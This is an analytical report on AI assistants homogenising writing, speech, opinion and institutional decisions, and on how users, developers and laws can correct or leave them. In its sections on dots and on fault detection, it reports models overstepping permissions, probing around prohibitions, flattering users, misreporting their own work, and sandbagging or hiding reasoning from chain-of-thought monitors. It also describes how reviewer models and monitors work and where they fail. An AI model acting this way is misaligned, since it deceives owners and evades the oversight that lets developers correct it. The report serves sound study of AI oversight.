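Similar assistants make people more alike only if people use what the assistants give them, and in writing, people do. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews several experiments, including one by Doshi and Hauser in which people who received ideas from a model wrote better stories that were also more similar to one another. It also describes an analysis by Sourati and colleagues of 880,000 texts, which found that style had become more uniform while the core content stayed the same. Choosing a different company's assistant may not reduce this effect much, since *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites work in which style converged even when writers used models from different companies.

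Speech has changed as well. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed 740,000 hours of talks and other recordings from before and after ChatGPT's release. According to *Role Reversals* in Communications of the ACM, they found that speakers had begun using more of the words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve" and "meticulous". Some speakers may have been reading scripts that an assistant wrote, and others may have picked up the words from colleagues. In either case, a change in vocabulary doesn't necessarily mean that speakers' opinions have changed.

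*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined style and substance separately in the code of 61,565 entries to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to solve the same data problem. Many programs need an arbitrary starting number, called a seed, and programmers have long liked 42 because of a joke in a Douglas Adams novel. Among entries with a seed, the share using 42 rose from roughly 40% when ChatGPT came out to 92% by May 2026. Variable names and routines for loading data also became more alike, but Burtch found no comparable convergence in how contestants approached the problem.

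His explanation is that people specify the choices they care about and leave the rest to the assistant. A contestant asks for a particular kind of model but doesn't mention the seed, so methods still vary between contestants while the assistant sets the seed to 42. This supports the view that people remain in charge, with two reservations. First, Kaggle rewards contestants for beating one another, which gives them a reason to differ that a hospital or a ministry may lack. Second, people don't always make the important choices themselves. The Greenfields analysts let an agent talk them into a measure of productivity, which is a substantive choice. If offices delegate methods as readily as contestants delegate seeds, their methods could converge too.

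Evidence on opinion is thinner. Spiro examined 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. Forecasts moved towards what language models would later predict, but after accounting for movement towards the true answer, no significant pull from the models remained. However, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after the start of February 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long. Metaculus forecasters were also considerably more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

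### Parliaments, ministries and courts

Institutions can magnify a lean that their members' assistants share. A committee might have nine members who would each otherwise be equally likely to vote either way. If all nine privately consult an assistant with the same lean, and each has an 86% chance of voting for the option it favours, that option wins a majority 99.6% of the time. The committee would almost never vote against the assistant's preference, even though each member would do so 14% of the time.

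Assistants already write a fair amount of official text. Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that language models had written or substantially modified about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases by late 2024, and up to 24% in corporate ones. In September 2025, the British MP Tom Tugendhat mocked colleagues in the House of Commons for beginning speeches with "I rise to speak", an Americanism he blamed on ChatGPT. Neither example shows that an assistant changed a policy, because an official can decide the position and use an assistant only for the wording.

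In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters, and only afterwards learned that ChatGPT had drafted it. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, said he hadn't thought of the draft's deadline for replacing the meters. He chose the goal and his colleagues could have rejected the ordinance, but part of it came from the assistant and none of the other councillors knew to ask about that.

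Senior officials have also asked assistants for advice. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used them for a second opinion. Earlier that year, *New Scientist* obtained records showing that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. A minister who asks what other countries have done may well be better informed as a result. But ministers in many countries could get the same account of what is normal, and each could treat it as independent confirmation.

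Courts are a clear example of how shared errors could matter. In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child was exempt from fees for therapy and quoted its answers in his ruling. Colombia's Constitutional Court later accepted that he had reached his decision without ChatGPT. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests that if many judges relied on such answers, they could make the same mistakes. When the models in its test got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. A judge who checked one assistant against several others could therefore become more confident in a wrong answer.

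In October 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft rulings that the judges later withdrew because of errors. The lawyers in a case can look up a quotation and find that it doesn't exist. They would have much more trouble spotting a draft that cited real cases but consistently favoured one reasonable reading of the law.

### Advice on how to vote

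The Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established online voting guides before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the same two parties came out on top in more than 56% of cases, whatever the user asked, and in more than 80% for one chatbot. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the authority urged voters not to rely on chatbots.

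The two parties were Geert Wilders's far-right PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of the Greens and Labour. Since they stand on opposite sides of Dutch politics, such advice would take votes from the parties in between without necessarily moving the country left or right. A test only for left-wing or right-wing bias could miss this.

The possible effect depends on how many people ask AI for voting advice. In a survey reported by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to do so, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. If a tenth of voters asked, their assistants all leaned the same way, and they followed the advice as closely as the Greenfields analysts did, a contest between two options would move by 3.6 points. That share of the 150 seats in the Dutch parliament is about five seats.

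The two parties lost 16 of their 62 seats in the election, and the centrist D66 won the most votes. This shows that other influences on voters were stronger than the chatbots' advice, but the two parties might have lost more seats without it.

### When people's answers become training data

An assistant's leanings could also grow stronger over time. People adopt what an assistant tells them and repeat it in posts, articles and conversations, and developers then train the next model on that text. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could entrench false beliefs.

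In their model, one AI and a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the true effect of a medicine. Each person keeps collecting imperfect evidence and reports an overall belief to the AI. The AI combines the reports and broadcasts the result, and each person adds it to their own evidence as if it came from an independent source. But the result is partly based on their own earlier reports, so they count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. The AI then combines their overconfident reports and broadcasts the result again.

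Let N be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. One full circuit multiplies the recycled confidence by:

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If each circuit multiplies the recycled confidence by 0.9, that confidence fades and the group eventually reaches the truth. If the factor is 1.1, the recycled confidence grows about 117-fold in 50 circuits. New evidence accumulates far more slowly, so it soon stops making any difference. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the factor above 1.

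A billion users would make lock-in certain only if the AI gave each person the same weight however many there were. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each individual less weight in a larger group. If training does the same, so that the weights on all users add up to a fixed total c, the condition for lock-in becomes cλ₂ > 1, which doesn't depend on the number of users. With λ₂ at 0.5, for example, lock-in would require the AI to give its users' combined beliefs more than twice the weight of its own evidence.

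The theorem also shows that the group will miss the truth, but not by how much. If people's errors are independent, a large group's early average is already close to the right answer, and the belief it locks in may be only slightly off. The danger is greater when everyone starts with the same mistake, because averaging can't remove it.

The model also assumes that people never talk to each other. Conversation alone wouldn't prevent lock-in, because friends can recycle a belief as easily as an AI can. It would help if they brought their own evidence and noticed where their other information came from. Real AI systems also learn from sources other than users' opinions, such as experiments and computer-checked proofs, so the model fits chemistry less well than it fits questions that evidence rarely settles.

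Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 artificial users, played by a small OpenAI model, who repeatedly consulted an authority that had learned its views from them. On all four topics, the users converged near one end of the scale. In the run about the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, their average belief moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9. Simple averaging would have left it near 0.5, so the shift must have come from how the language model summarised or revised opinions, and people might not behave the same way.

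Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is mixed, and they call it preliminary. They analysed 837,989 conversations on a public site that gave access to ChatGPT's models, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what people wrote. Over about a year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. Variety turned downwards after each of three model updates. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. An update may also change what people use a model for, so they could write about a narrower range of topics without holding a narrower range of beliefs.

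One of Spiro's findings is evidence against the feedback loop. Before ChatGPT's release, the pattern of human forecasters' errors across subjects had a correlation of 0.87 with the pattern later found in models' errors. After the release, that correlation disappeared. The evidence is weak because it covers only five subject areas, but it fits the simpler explanation that models inherited people's biases and haven't yet passed them back.

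### Personal assistants and good reasons to agree

Personalisation could make assistants' biases differ from user to user. If every user's assistant had its own bias, the number of assistants in the formula would be very large, and only the correlation between their biases would matter. Assistants that learned each buyer's priorities would recommend local hinges to one firm and cheap ones to another, so total purchases of each kind would roughly reflect the buyers' own aims.

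But an assistant can also match its users by flattering them. The totals would again stay the same, while each person grew surer of what they already thought. Qiu and colleagues warn that personalisation may only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. In their model, a single user and a personal assistant can lock in a false belief if λ₁λ₂ exceeds 1, which requires at least one of them to give the other's view more weight than its own, as a sycophantic assistant might well do. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), which models how writers and assistants adapt to each other, likewise treats whether people share an assistant and whether their writing feeds back into it as separate design choices.

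Personalisation also works only where the assistant has information about the user. Few people have ever expressed a view on random seeds or on how to weight farms in an average, so almost everyone's assistant falls back on its default for such questions.

People may also agree more because they are right more often. If assistants persuade a million people that antibiotics don't cure colds, opinions converge, and the lost variety isn't worth restoring. Greater agreement is concerning when the options are equally defensible, when people's aims differ, or when the shared answer is wrong.

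An assistant can make its users more accurate and also make them more likely to share the same errors. Suppose 100 judges working alone each get 80% of legal questions right and make their mistakes independently. On a typical question, about 20 of them are wrong, and their conflicting rulings alert the appeal court. If all 100 adopt an assistant that is right 90% of the time and always follow it, they make half as many mistakes. But on one question in ten, all 100 make the same mistake, and there are no conflicting rulings to alert the appeal court.

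## Can people still correct, replace or leave an assistant?

A mistake that everyone shares does limited damage if somebody finds it soon and can undo it. Similarly, people who rely on an assistant give up little control if they can overrule it, get its maker to fix it or switch to another one. Users, developers and lawmakers all have some means of doing this, but only a few of those means have really been tested.

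### What a dot may do without asking

OpenAI gives owners of its always-on agents, called dots, several controls. The owner first connects apps and chooses what the dot may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. The dot starts with whatever ChatGPT already remembers about the owner.

A dot follows a confirmation policy, OpenAI's instructions on when to seek the owner's consent before acting. For ChatGPT's connected apps in general, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a consent request as a card that lets the user deny the action or allow it once. A second AI model also reviews certain actions before they happen. If it classifies one as unsafe, it blocks the action and instructs the agent not to try anything similar.

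Buying something takes the most effort from the owner. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the owner reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with a security check such as a fingerprint. OpenAI expects people to delegate more of this over time. Signing in to a website takes less effort because one approval can cover many later visits. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the owner approves a saved login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the owner clears the cookies.

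These controls govern what a dot does much more than how it chooses. Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that authorising an agent to spend money doesn't authorise it to exercise judgement. If the purchasing manager bought her hinges this way, the last screen would show the hinges, the price and the card, but not the firms her assistant had rejected.

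OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the company's tests of whether dots, which run on GPT-6 Astra, stay within their limits. In 17 simulated jobs, someone explicitly changed the dot's permissions partway through, and the dot adapted correctly every time. This is encouraging, although with so few cases the true failure rate could still be as high as 16%.

Dots did worse with limits that nobody had stated. In another test, they worked through a series of related tasks and had to infer from records and common sense what each task allowed. They overstepped in 8.6% of seven-task series and 19.7% of twelve-task series. If every task had carried the same risk, the rate for twelve tasks would have been only about 14%, so dots may get worse at keeping tasks apart as the number of tasks grows. None of these violations was severe. A typical one was carrying information from one task into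 an unrelated one, which many owners wouldn't mind and few would notice.

In 15% to 17% of test runs, the same model looked for a way around a warning that prohibited an action. In a separate test, it never completed an action that the reviewing model had blocked. An owner who really wants to prevent something is therefore better off withholding access than asking the dot to be careful.

### Do people read what they approve?

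Asking people to approve an assistant's actions protects them only if they sometimes refuse for good reasons. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that users approved them without checking. At that rate, users would refuse 70 of every 1,000 requests. If 20 of the 1,000 were harmful, users might have refused all 20 or none of them.

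People also supervise differently as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while very experienced users did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving each step, which may be a better use of their attention. Part of the difference could also be that people who had bad experiences with the agent stopped using it.

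Until April 2026, OpenAI's programmers and customers had to either approve actions frequently in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or give it full access and lose most of their oversight. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the alternative that OpenAI then introduced. A separate agent approves or denies any action that would take Codex outside its sandbox, the closed-off area where it may work freely. OpenAI later adapted this reviewer for dots.

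A reviewing model doesn't get tired, so it may well catch more than a person who clicks "allow" forty times a day. But it also moves a decision from the user to a model that OpenAI trained, which applies a policy that OpenAI wrote. In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult cases, the reviewer did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action, which is when the user's own answer matters most.

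Checking an agent's work also takes up some of the time the agent is meant to save. The journalist Casey Newton estimated that his dot did about two hours of work for roughly 15 minutes of his own effort, Newsroom America reports. If he had checked everything thoroughly, he would have lost much of that saving. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT's earlier agent had a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise it on certain sites, which a dot's user can't do while asleep.

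Programmers are well placed to supervise agents because they often have tests that show whether the agent's code runs. Someone who has a dot answer email or shop for them has no such test, so the Claude Code figures probably overstate how well people supervise agents at home.

### The cost of leaving

A dissatisfied user can also switch to another assistant. ChatGPT's shrinking share of web traffic suggests that many users of ordinary chatbots do. A chatbot that starts every conversation afresh is easy to replace because the user loses nothing by switching.

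An assistant's memory of its user makes it harder to leave. Suppose a woman has spent six hours, a few minutes at a time, teaching her assistant how she likes things done. A rival would save her an extra five minutes a week, but she would have to teach it from scratch, and making up those six hours would take 72 weeks. She might sensibly stay. The company that owns her assistant could then let the service get a little worse, or favour sellers that pay it slightly more than it does now, and still keep her.

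Companies can make switching easier by letting people take their data with them. OpenAI lets users export their ChatGPT history. In early 2026 Anthropic began offering a way to import memories into Claude. The user pastes a request into the old assistant, which writes out what it has stored, and the user then gives the result to Claude. This is quick, but the result may be incomplete if the old assistant leaves something out. European law gives people a right to move personal data they have provided to a company. Regulators interpret this to include records of people's activity but not what the company has inferred from those records, and an assistant's information about its user is largely inferred.

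Leaving an agent takes further work. Someone who leaves a dot has to disconnect its apps, end its website sessions, write new rules for its successor and find out which jobs it has left unfinished. This is harder for an owner who has got used to the dot and may no longer remember which bills it was monitoring. Employees may not be able to choose, because their employer decides which company's assistant they use. According to OpenAI, dots became available by default to eligible ChatGPT Enterprise customers on 18 November 2026 unless an administrator opted out.

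Going back to doing the work unaided is the hardest way to leave an assistant, because it requires people who still know how. A furniture maker whose buyers haven't compared suppliers for three years may have no one left who can compare them unaided. For now, people can easily stop using an assistant for chat, but leaving gets steadily harder as they give it more memory and more jobs.

### Four days of flattery

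Users can't repair a model themselves, so the developer has to correct most faults. OpenAI's fastest well-documented correction followed an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people so heavily that they began posting examples of it praising plainly bad ideas.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what went wrong with the update. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of memory. It also added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate agreeable answers well, and together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

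OpenAI did not catch the problem before release because none of the tests it used to decide on a launch specifically measured sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

OpenAI responded quickly once people complained. It changed the model's hidden instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to stop a launch, even when other measurements looked good.

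Users exposed the flattery by complaining about it, although users' ratings had helped to cause it. A rating records whether someone liked an answer, but the people who complained had noticed a pattern across many answers. They could see it because the flattery was absurd. A milder version might have kept getting good ratings for months.

### The model people wanted back

GPT-4o itself was harder to remove than the update. OpenAI took it out of ChatGPT without warning when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users were distressed or furious, and MEXC reports that they found GPT-5 colder and less supportive. Within about a day of the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users. OpenAI did so and also made GPT-5 warmer. Altman later told reporters that the company had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout".

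This was in one sense a success for human direction, because a company changed an assistant, its users objected, and the company gave way within days. Some users objected for ordinary reasons, such as that instructions they had written for GPT-4o no longer worked.

Yet OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and part of what people missed may have been the sycophancy. Someone who has come to depend on constant agreement will miss it when it is removed. If enough of these people pay for a subscription, the developer has a commercial reason to bring the fault back. Developers can expect more resistance to fixing an assistant's faults when people are more attached to it.

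OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Futurism quoted the company as saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that could be as many as 800,000 people. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, so the percentage understates the model's popularity among people who could still choose it. The company had about 50 million paying customers that month, so as many as one in sixty could have been choosing GPT-4o each day.

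Some users were angry again, but this time OpenAI had given about two weeks' notice and did not reverse its decision. Lawsuits over the model had also been filed by then, and a California judge consolidated 13 cases alleging that GPT-4o had caused psychological harm, according to Analytics Insight's *GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 No Longer Available on ChatGPT*. Neither the allegations nor a person's attachment to a model proves harm. But the six months between the two removals show how long attachment can delay a correction, even when the developer has complete technical control.

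### The model that OpenAI held back

Developers avoid this problem if they find a fault before anyone has grown fond of the model. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done and more likely to push ahead without asking permission. It also sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

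Both faults would have undermined the approvals described above, because an owner can't refuse an action the agent never asks about or reverse one it conceals. The model's greater ability would have made this worse, since an owner has fewer chances to notice a problem when the agent finishes more work alone.

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. The next day OpenAI launched dots on the older GPT-6 Astra, which it considers much better aligned, meaning that the model behaves more as people want it to. Giving up a stronger model on the eve of a major product launch was costly, and this is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release. But no law required OpenAI to do it, and a company under more financial pressure might have decided differently.

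### How well developers can see faults

The cancellation shows what developers do about faults they detect, but it isn't evidence about the ones they miss. OpenAI looks for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before answering. OpenAI reports that this has become harder. GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers told GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected.

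GPT-6 Astra did this under instruction, and in most other respects it looked better than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often. Together, the two findings make the drop in flags hard to interpret, because it could mean that the model misbehaves less or that its misbehaviour is harder to see. OpenAI acknowledges that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable.

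METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reached a similar verdict on Anthropic in an October 2026 review. It assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, or behaviour at odds with what their developers intended. METR's best guess was that the claim was right as of July, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

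METR was concerned with catastrophe. An assistant that slightly favours one hinge maker is a far smaller problem, but probably harder to find, because no single answer looks wrong. In November, OpenAI reported that one of its models had sometimes done worse work on safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this.

More outsiders are gaining close access to AI companies' systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from the same month, announces that METR and three other organisations will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of results. AsiaOne's *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September the leaders of six AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic,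 signed an accord with President Trump promising internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The accord is voluntary, so its effect depends on whether companies act on reports they dislike.

### What the law requires

A legal duty could still bind such a company. The European Union's AI Act has the most direct rule, which has mattered more for agents since OpenAI extended dots to the European Economic Area on 2 December 2026. Since February 2025 the Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company can break the rule by distorting people's behaviour even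 if it didn't intend to. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban would probably cover an adviser that secretly steered people into ruinous loans, but probably not an assistant that cost each buyer $3 by recommending the headphones with the higher commission, because no buyer would suffer significant harm even if together they lost millions. It would be even less likely to cover the agent in the Greenfields trial, which swayed analysts by arguing honestly for one side. Most of the influence researchers have measured so far therefore falls outside the ban, apart from experiments in which an adviser was secretly instructed to mislead.

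The Act's rules on human oversight are closer to what a purchasing manager needs. Developers must build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

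None of these oversight duties applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Even then, they will cover a bank that uses AI to assess borrowers, but not a person who asks an assistant which bank to choose or has it order hinges, because those are not high-risk uses.

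American states have moved faster on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. These laws are in force in two large states:

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Suicide and self-harm | Operators must detect warning signs and refer users to crisis services | Operators must have a protocol and publish it |
| Reminders that the chatbot is an AI | For all users, at least every three hours in a long conversation | For users known to be minors, every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break |
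| Who can sue | The attorney general | People whom a violation has injured |

Washington and Oregon also passed laws in 2026, which take effect in January 2027. The suicide protocols could save lives. The reminders that an assistant is a machine are less likely to protect people from its influence. People who grieved for GPT-4o already knew it was a machine, and in the Cornell experiments, warning people that an assistant was biased did not reduce its effect on them.

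China's national rules on humanlike AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, address dependence more directly. They prohibit providers from encouraging emotional dependence or using emotional manipulation to push people into unreasonable decisions. Providers must remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use, offer an easy way to leave, and not obstruct anyone who uses it. But the rules exempt services such as work assistants and question-answering tools if these don't involve continuing emotional interaction. As in America, the companion rules therefore mostly don't cover assistants that shape what people buy or believe without acting as companions.

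### Which corrections have worked

OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering update and its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra are the best evidence that correction works in practice. Users also got GPT-4o back, which showed that a company will listen to them, whether or not they were right. People have left one chatbot for another in large numbers. The controls on dots have done fairly well in OpenAI's own tests, particularly when somebody stated a limit clearly, but dots have been in ordinary use for only two months.

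The European oversight duties don't apply until the end of 2027, and the six companies have not yet carried out the audits they promised. The ban on manipulation is law, but it requires proof of a kind of harm that most small biases don't cause. The right to take one's data elsewhere excludes much of what makes an agent hard to replace.

Each successful correction came after somebody noticed the fault. The flattery was obvious within two days, GPT-4o disappeared overnight, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests that OpenAI had designed to detect the fault. When an assistant leads many people towards the same defensible option, none of them has a reason to complain, deny it permission or leave. OpenAI could reverse this tendency within a day, as it did with the flattery, but only after someone had measured it.

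## Measurements that would tell the views apart

Researchers can measure tendencies that no user complains about, but a single number often fits more than one view. If a purchasing manager agrees with her assistant 95% of the time, she may have stopped thinking about hinges, or she may have an excellent assistant. The views differ more clearly in what they predict across several measures:

| Measure | Influence is accumulating in assistants | People remain in charge | Control passes to those who tune assistants |
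|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Rises with months of use, even on important decisions | Stays low on decisions people care about | Is high, and assistants' usual leans suit their owners |
| Planted errors and bad advice | The same people catch fewer as advice improves | People still catch the costly ones | People miss slanted advice that profits the owner |
| Real conversations | The same users hand over weightier decisions each month | Users keep setting the aims | Patterns shift when the company changes the model |
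| Withdrawal | Skills fade, and people delegate more afterwards | Skills recover, and people take back what matters to them | People return to the same company even if a rival suits them better |
| Spread of choices | Narrows among users of every assistant | Narrows only on details | Moves after an update, in the owner's favour |
| Institutions | AI decides more, and nobody can reverse it | AI does more of the work, but people set the aims | A few providers handle most decisions |
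| Tests of models | All assistants support users' judgement less over time | Support improves where customers demand it | Support varies with each company's priorities |
| Time to correction | Grows as reliance grows | Is short even for subtle faults | Is short for faults that cost the owner money and long for profitable ones |

### How far a lean moves people

The flip rate measures influence most directly. It is the share of people who choose an option when the agent argues for it, minus the share who choose it when the agent argues against it. In the Greenfields trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, 86% of the choices matched the agent's randomly assigned lean. If the two options were otherwise equally popular, 86% of analysts would choose option A when the agent argued for it and 14% would when it argued against it, a flip rate of 72 percentage points. If A were the natural favourite,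 the two figures might be 98% and 26%, which still differ by 72 points.

Companies could more easily count how often users accept a recommendation, but that is a poor substitute for the flip rate. Suppose 95% of buyers choose a certain hinge when their assistant recommends it, and 90% choose it when the assistant recommends a different one. Nearly everyone accepts the recommendation for that hinge, but the flip rate is only 5 points.

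Odds can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a small shift look large. Nonalgorithmic reports that the secretly misaligned advisers in the experiment raised the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five to eight times. The odds also rise more than five times when an option goes from 2% to 10% of choices, although only eight people in a hundred have moved. The shifts in the experiment were much larger than that, but a reader can't tell from the odds alone.

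One trial measures influence at a single time, but the view that influence is accumulating predicts a rise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 72 to 77 points at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 2,800 decisions in each of the two years compared. The actual number needed is higher, because several decisions by the same person carry less information than the same number by different people. The Greenfields trial had 200 decisions. No developer regularly publishes flip rates.

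Surveys can't fill the gap. Turner concludes from the Greenfields results that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. KIberblick advises people to note which option they prefer before they prompt an agent, and an employer could collect such notes and count how often people switch. But many of the analysts probably had no opinion before the agent spoke, and making people form one first changes the behaviour the employer wants to observe.

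A flip rate also doesn't show whether an assistant leans by accident or for profit. To learn that, researchers have to find out which way the assistant leans when nobody has given it a side, and whether that benefits the company that owns it. If Muse had a flip rate of 50 points on headphones and usually favoured the sellers that paid Meta the highest fees, that would be strong evidence that control was passing to Meta.

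### Whether people catch bad advice

A person can follow good advice closely and still be in charge, provided she rejects bad advice. Researchers test this by planting errors and seeing whether people catch them. In a study by researchers at Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute, 416 people judged whether an AI's answers were right, some of them with help from an AI assistant. Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, reports that overall accuracy was 62.5% without help and 61.7% or 64.5% with it, depending on the assistant. But people caught wrong answers 36.7% of the time without help and only 20.6% with it. Overall accuracy barely changed because people with help were also more likely to accept right answers.

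The catch rate is also misleading by itself, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. At the rates in that study, people would catch about 37 of the errors without help and 21 with it. If help also reduced the share of good answers they wrongly rejected from 20% to 10%, they would keep 90 more good answers and accept 16 more bad ones. The help would then be worthwhile unless accepting a bad answer did more than about 5.6 times as much damage as rejecting a good one, which may well be the case for advice about medicines but probably not for restaurant tips.

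People can also protect themselves by declining to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants said they didn't know 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with it, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. With AI, their accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while their confidence rose from 30% to 76%.

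Because the advice was always wrong, these experiments can't show whether AI helps or harms people on balance. They do show that people may not notice when a question is outside what an assistant can reliably answer. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes made participants follow the AI less and suspend judgement more often, which gives some support to the view that people take more care when something is at stake. However, they still suspended judgement far less often than people without AI.

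HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes an experiment by Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at Boston Consulting Group, in which managers reviewed an AI's work less carefully when they thought of it as a coworker rather than as software. A company that compared the share of AI errors its managers caught before and after it began calling the software a coworker could mistake this effect for a loss of skill.

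So far, researchers have mostly measured error-catching in single experiments. Employers could measure it continuously, as airport security services do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to test their screeners. A furniture maker could slip an unsuitable supplier into its assistant's recommendations and cancel any order that resulted. It would have to do this rarely, because people who expect an error in every batch will look harder than they normally do. Researchers could also have people think aloud as they work, as participants did in the data-science study that Iqbal co-wrote, to distinguish those who examined an answer and missed the flaw from those who never examined it.

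### Beyond a single conversation

Audits use a model to rate a large sample of real chats, which avoids the artificiality of experiments. But privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to one chat at a time, so they could mostly measure the potential for harm.

The views lead to different predictions about how the same people will change over months, so an audit of separate chats can't test them. A company could test them without showing anyone a transcript. For each account, it would calculate the share of consequential decisions the user handed over to the assistant in the first month and in the twelfth, then release only the average change across accounts.

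A study would also have to follow people who stop using their assistants. Suppose 40 of 100 new users hand over 10% of their decisions and the other 60 hand over 40%, for an average of 28%. If the cautious 40 cancel their accounts, the average among the remaining users rises to 40%, even though nobody has changed how much they delegate.

An auditor should also check the model's ratings against facts from outside the chats. Anthropic reports that METR did this in its study of coding agents. METR had Claude estimate how long tasks would take without AI, and found that the estimates correlated with known times from an earlier study of developers. For personal advice, the equivalent would be to ask consenting users a month later what they did and whether they regret it.

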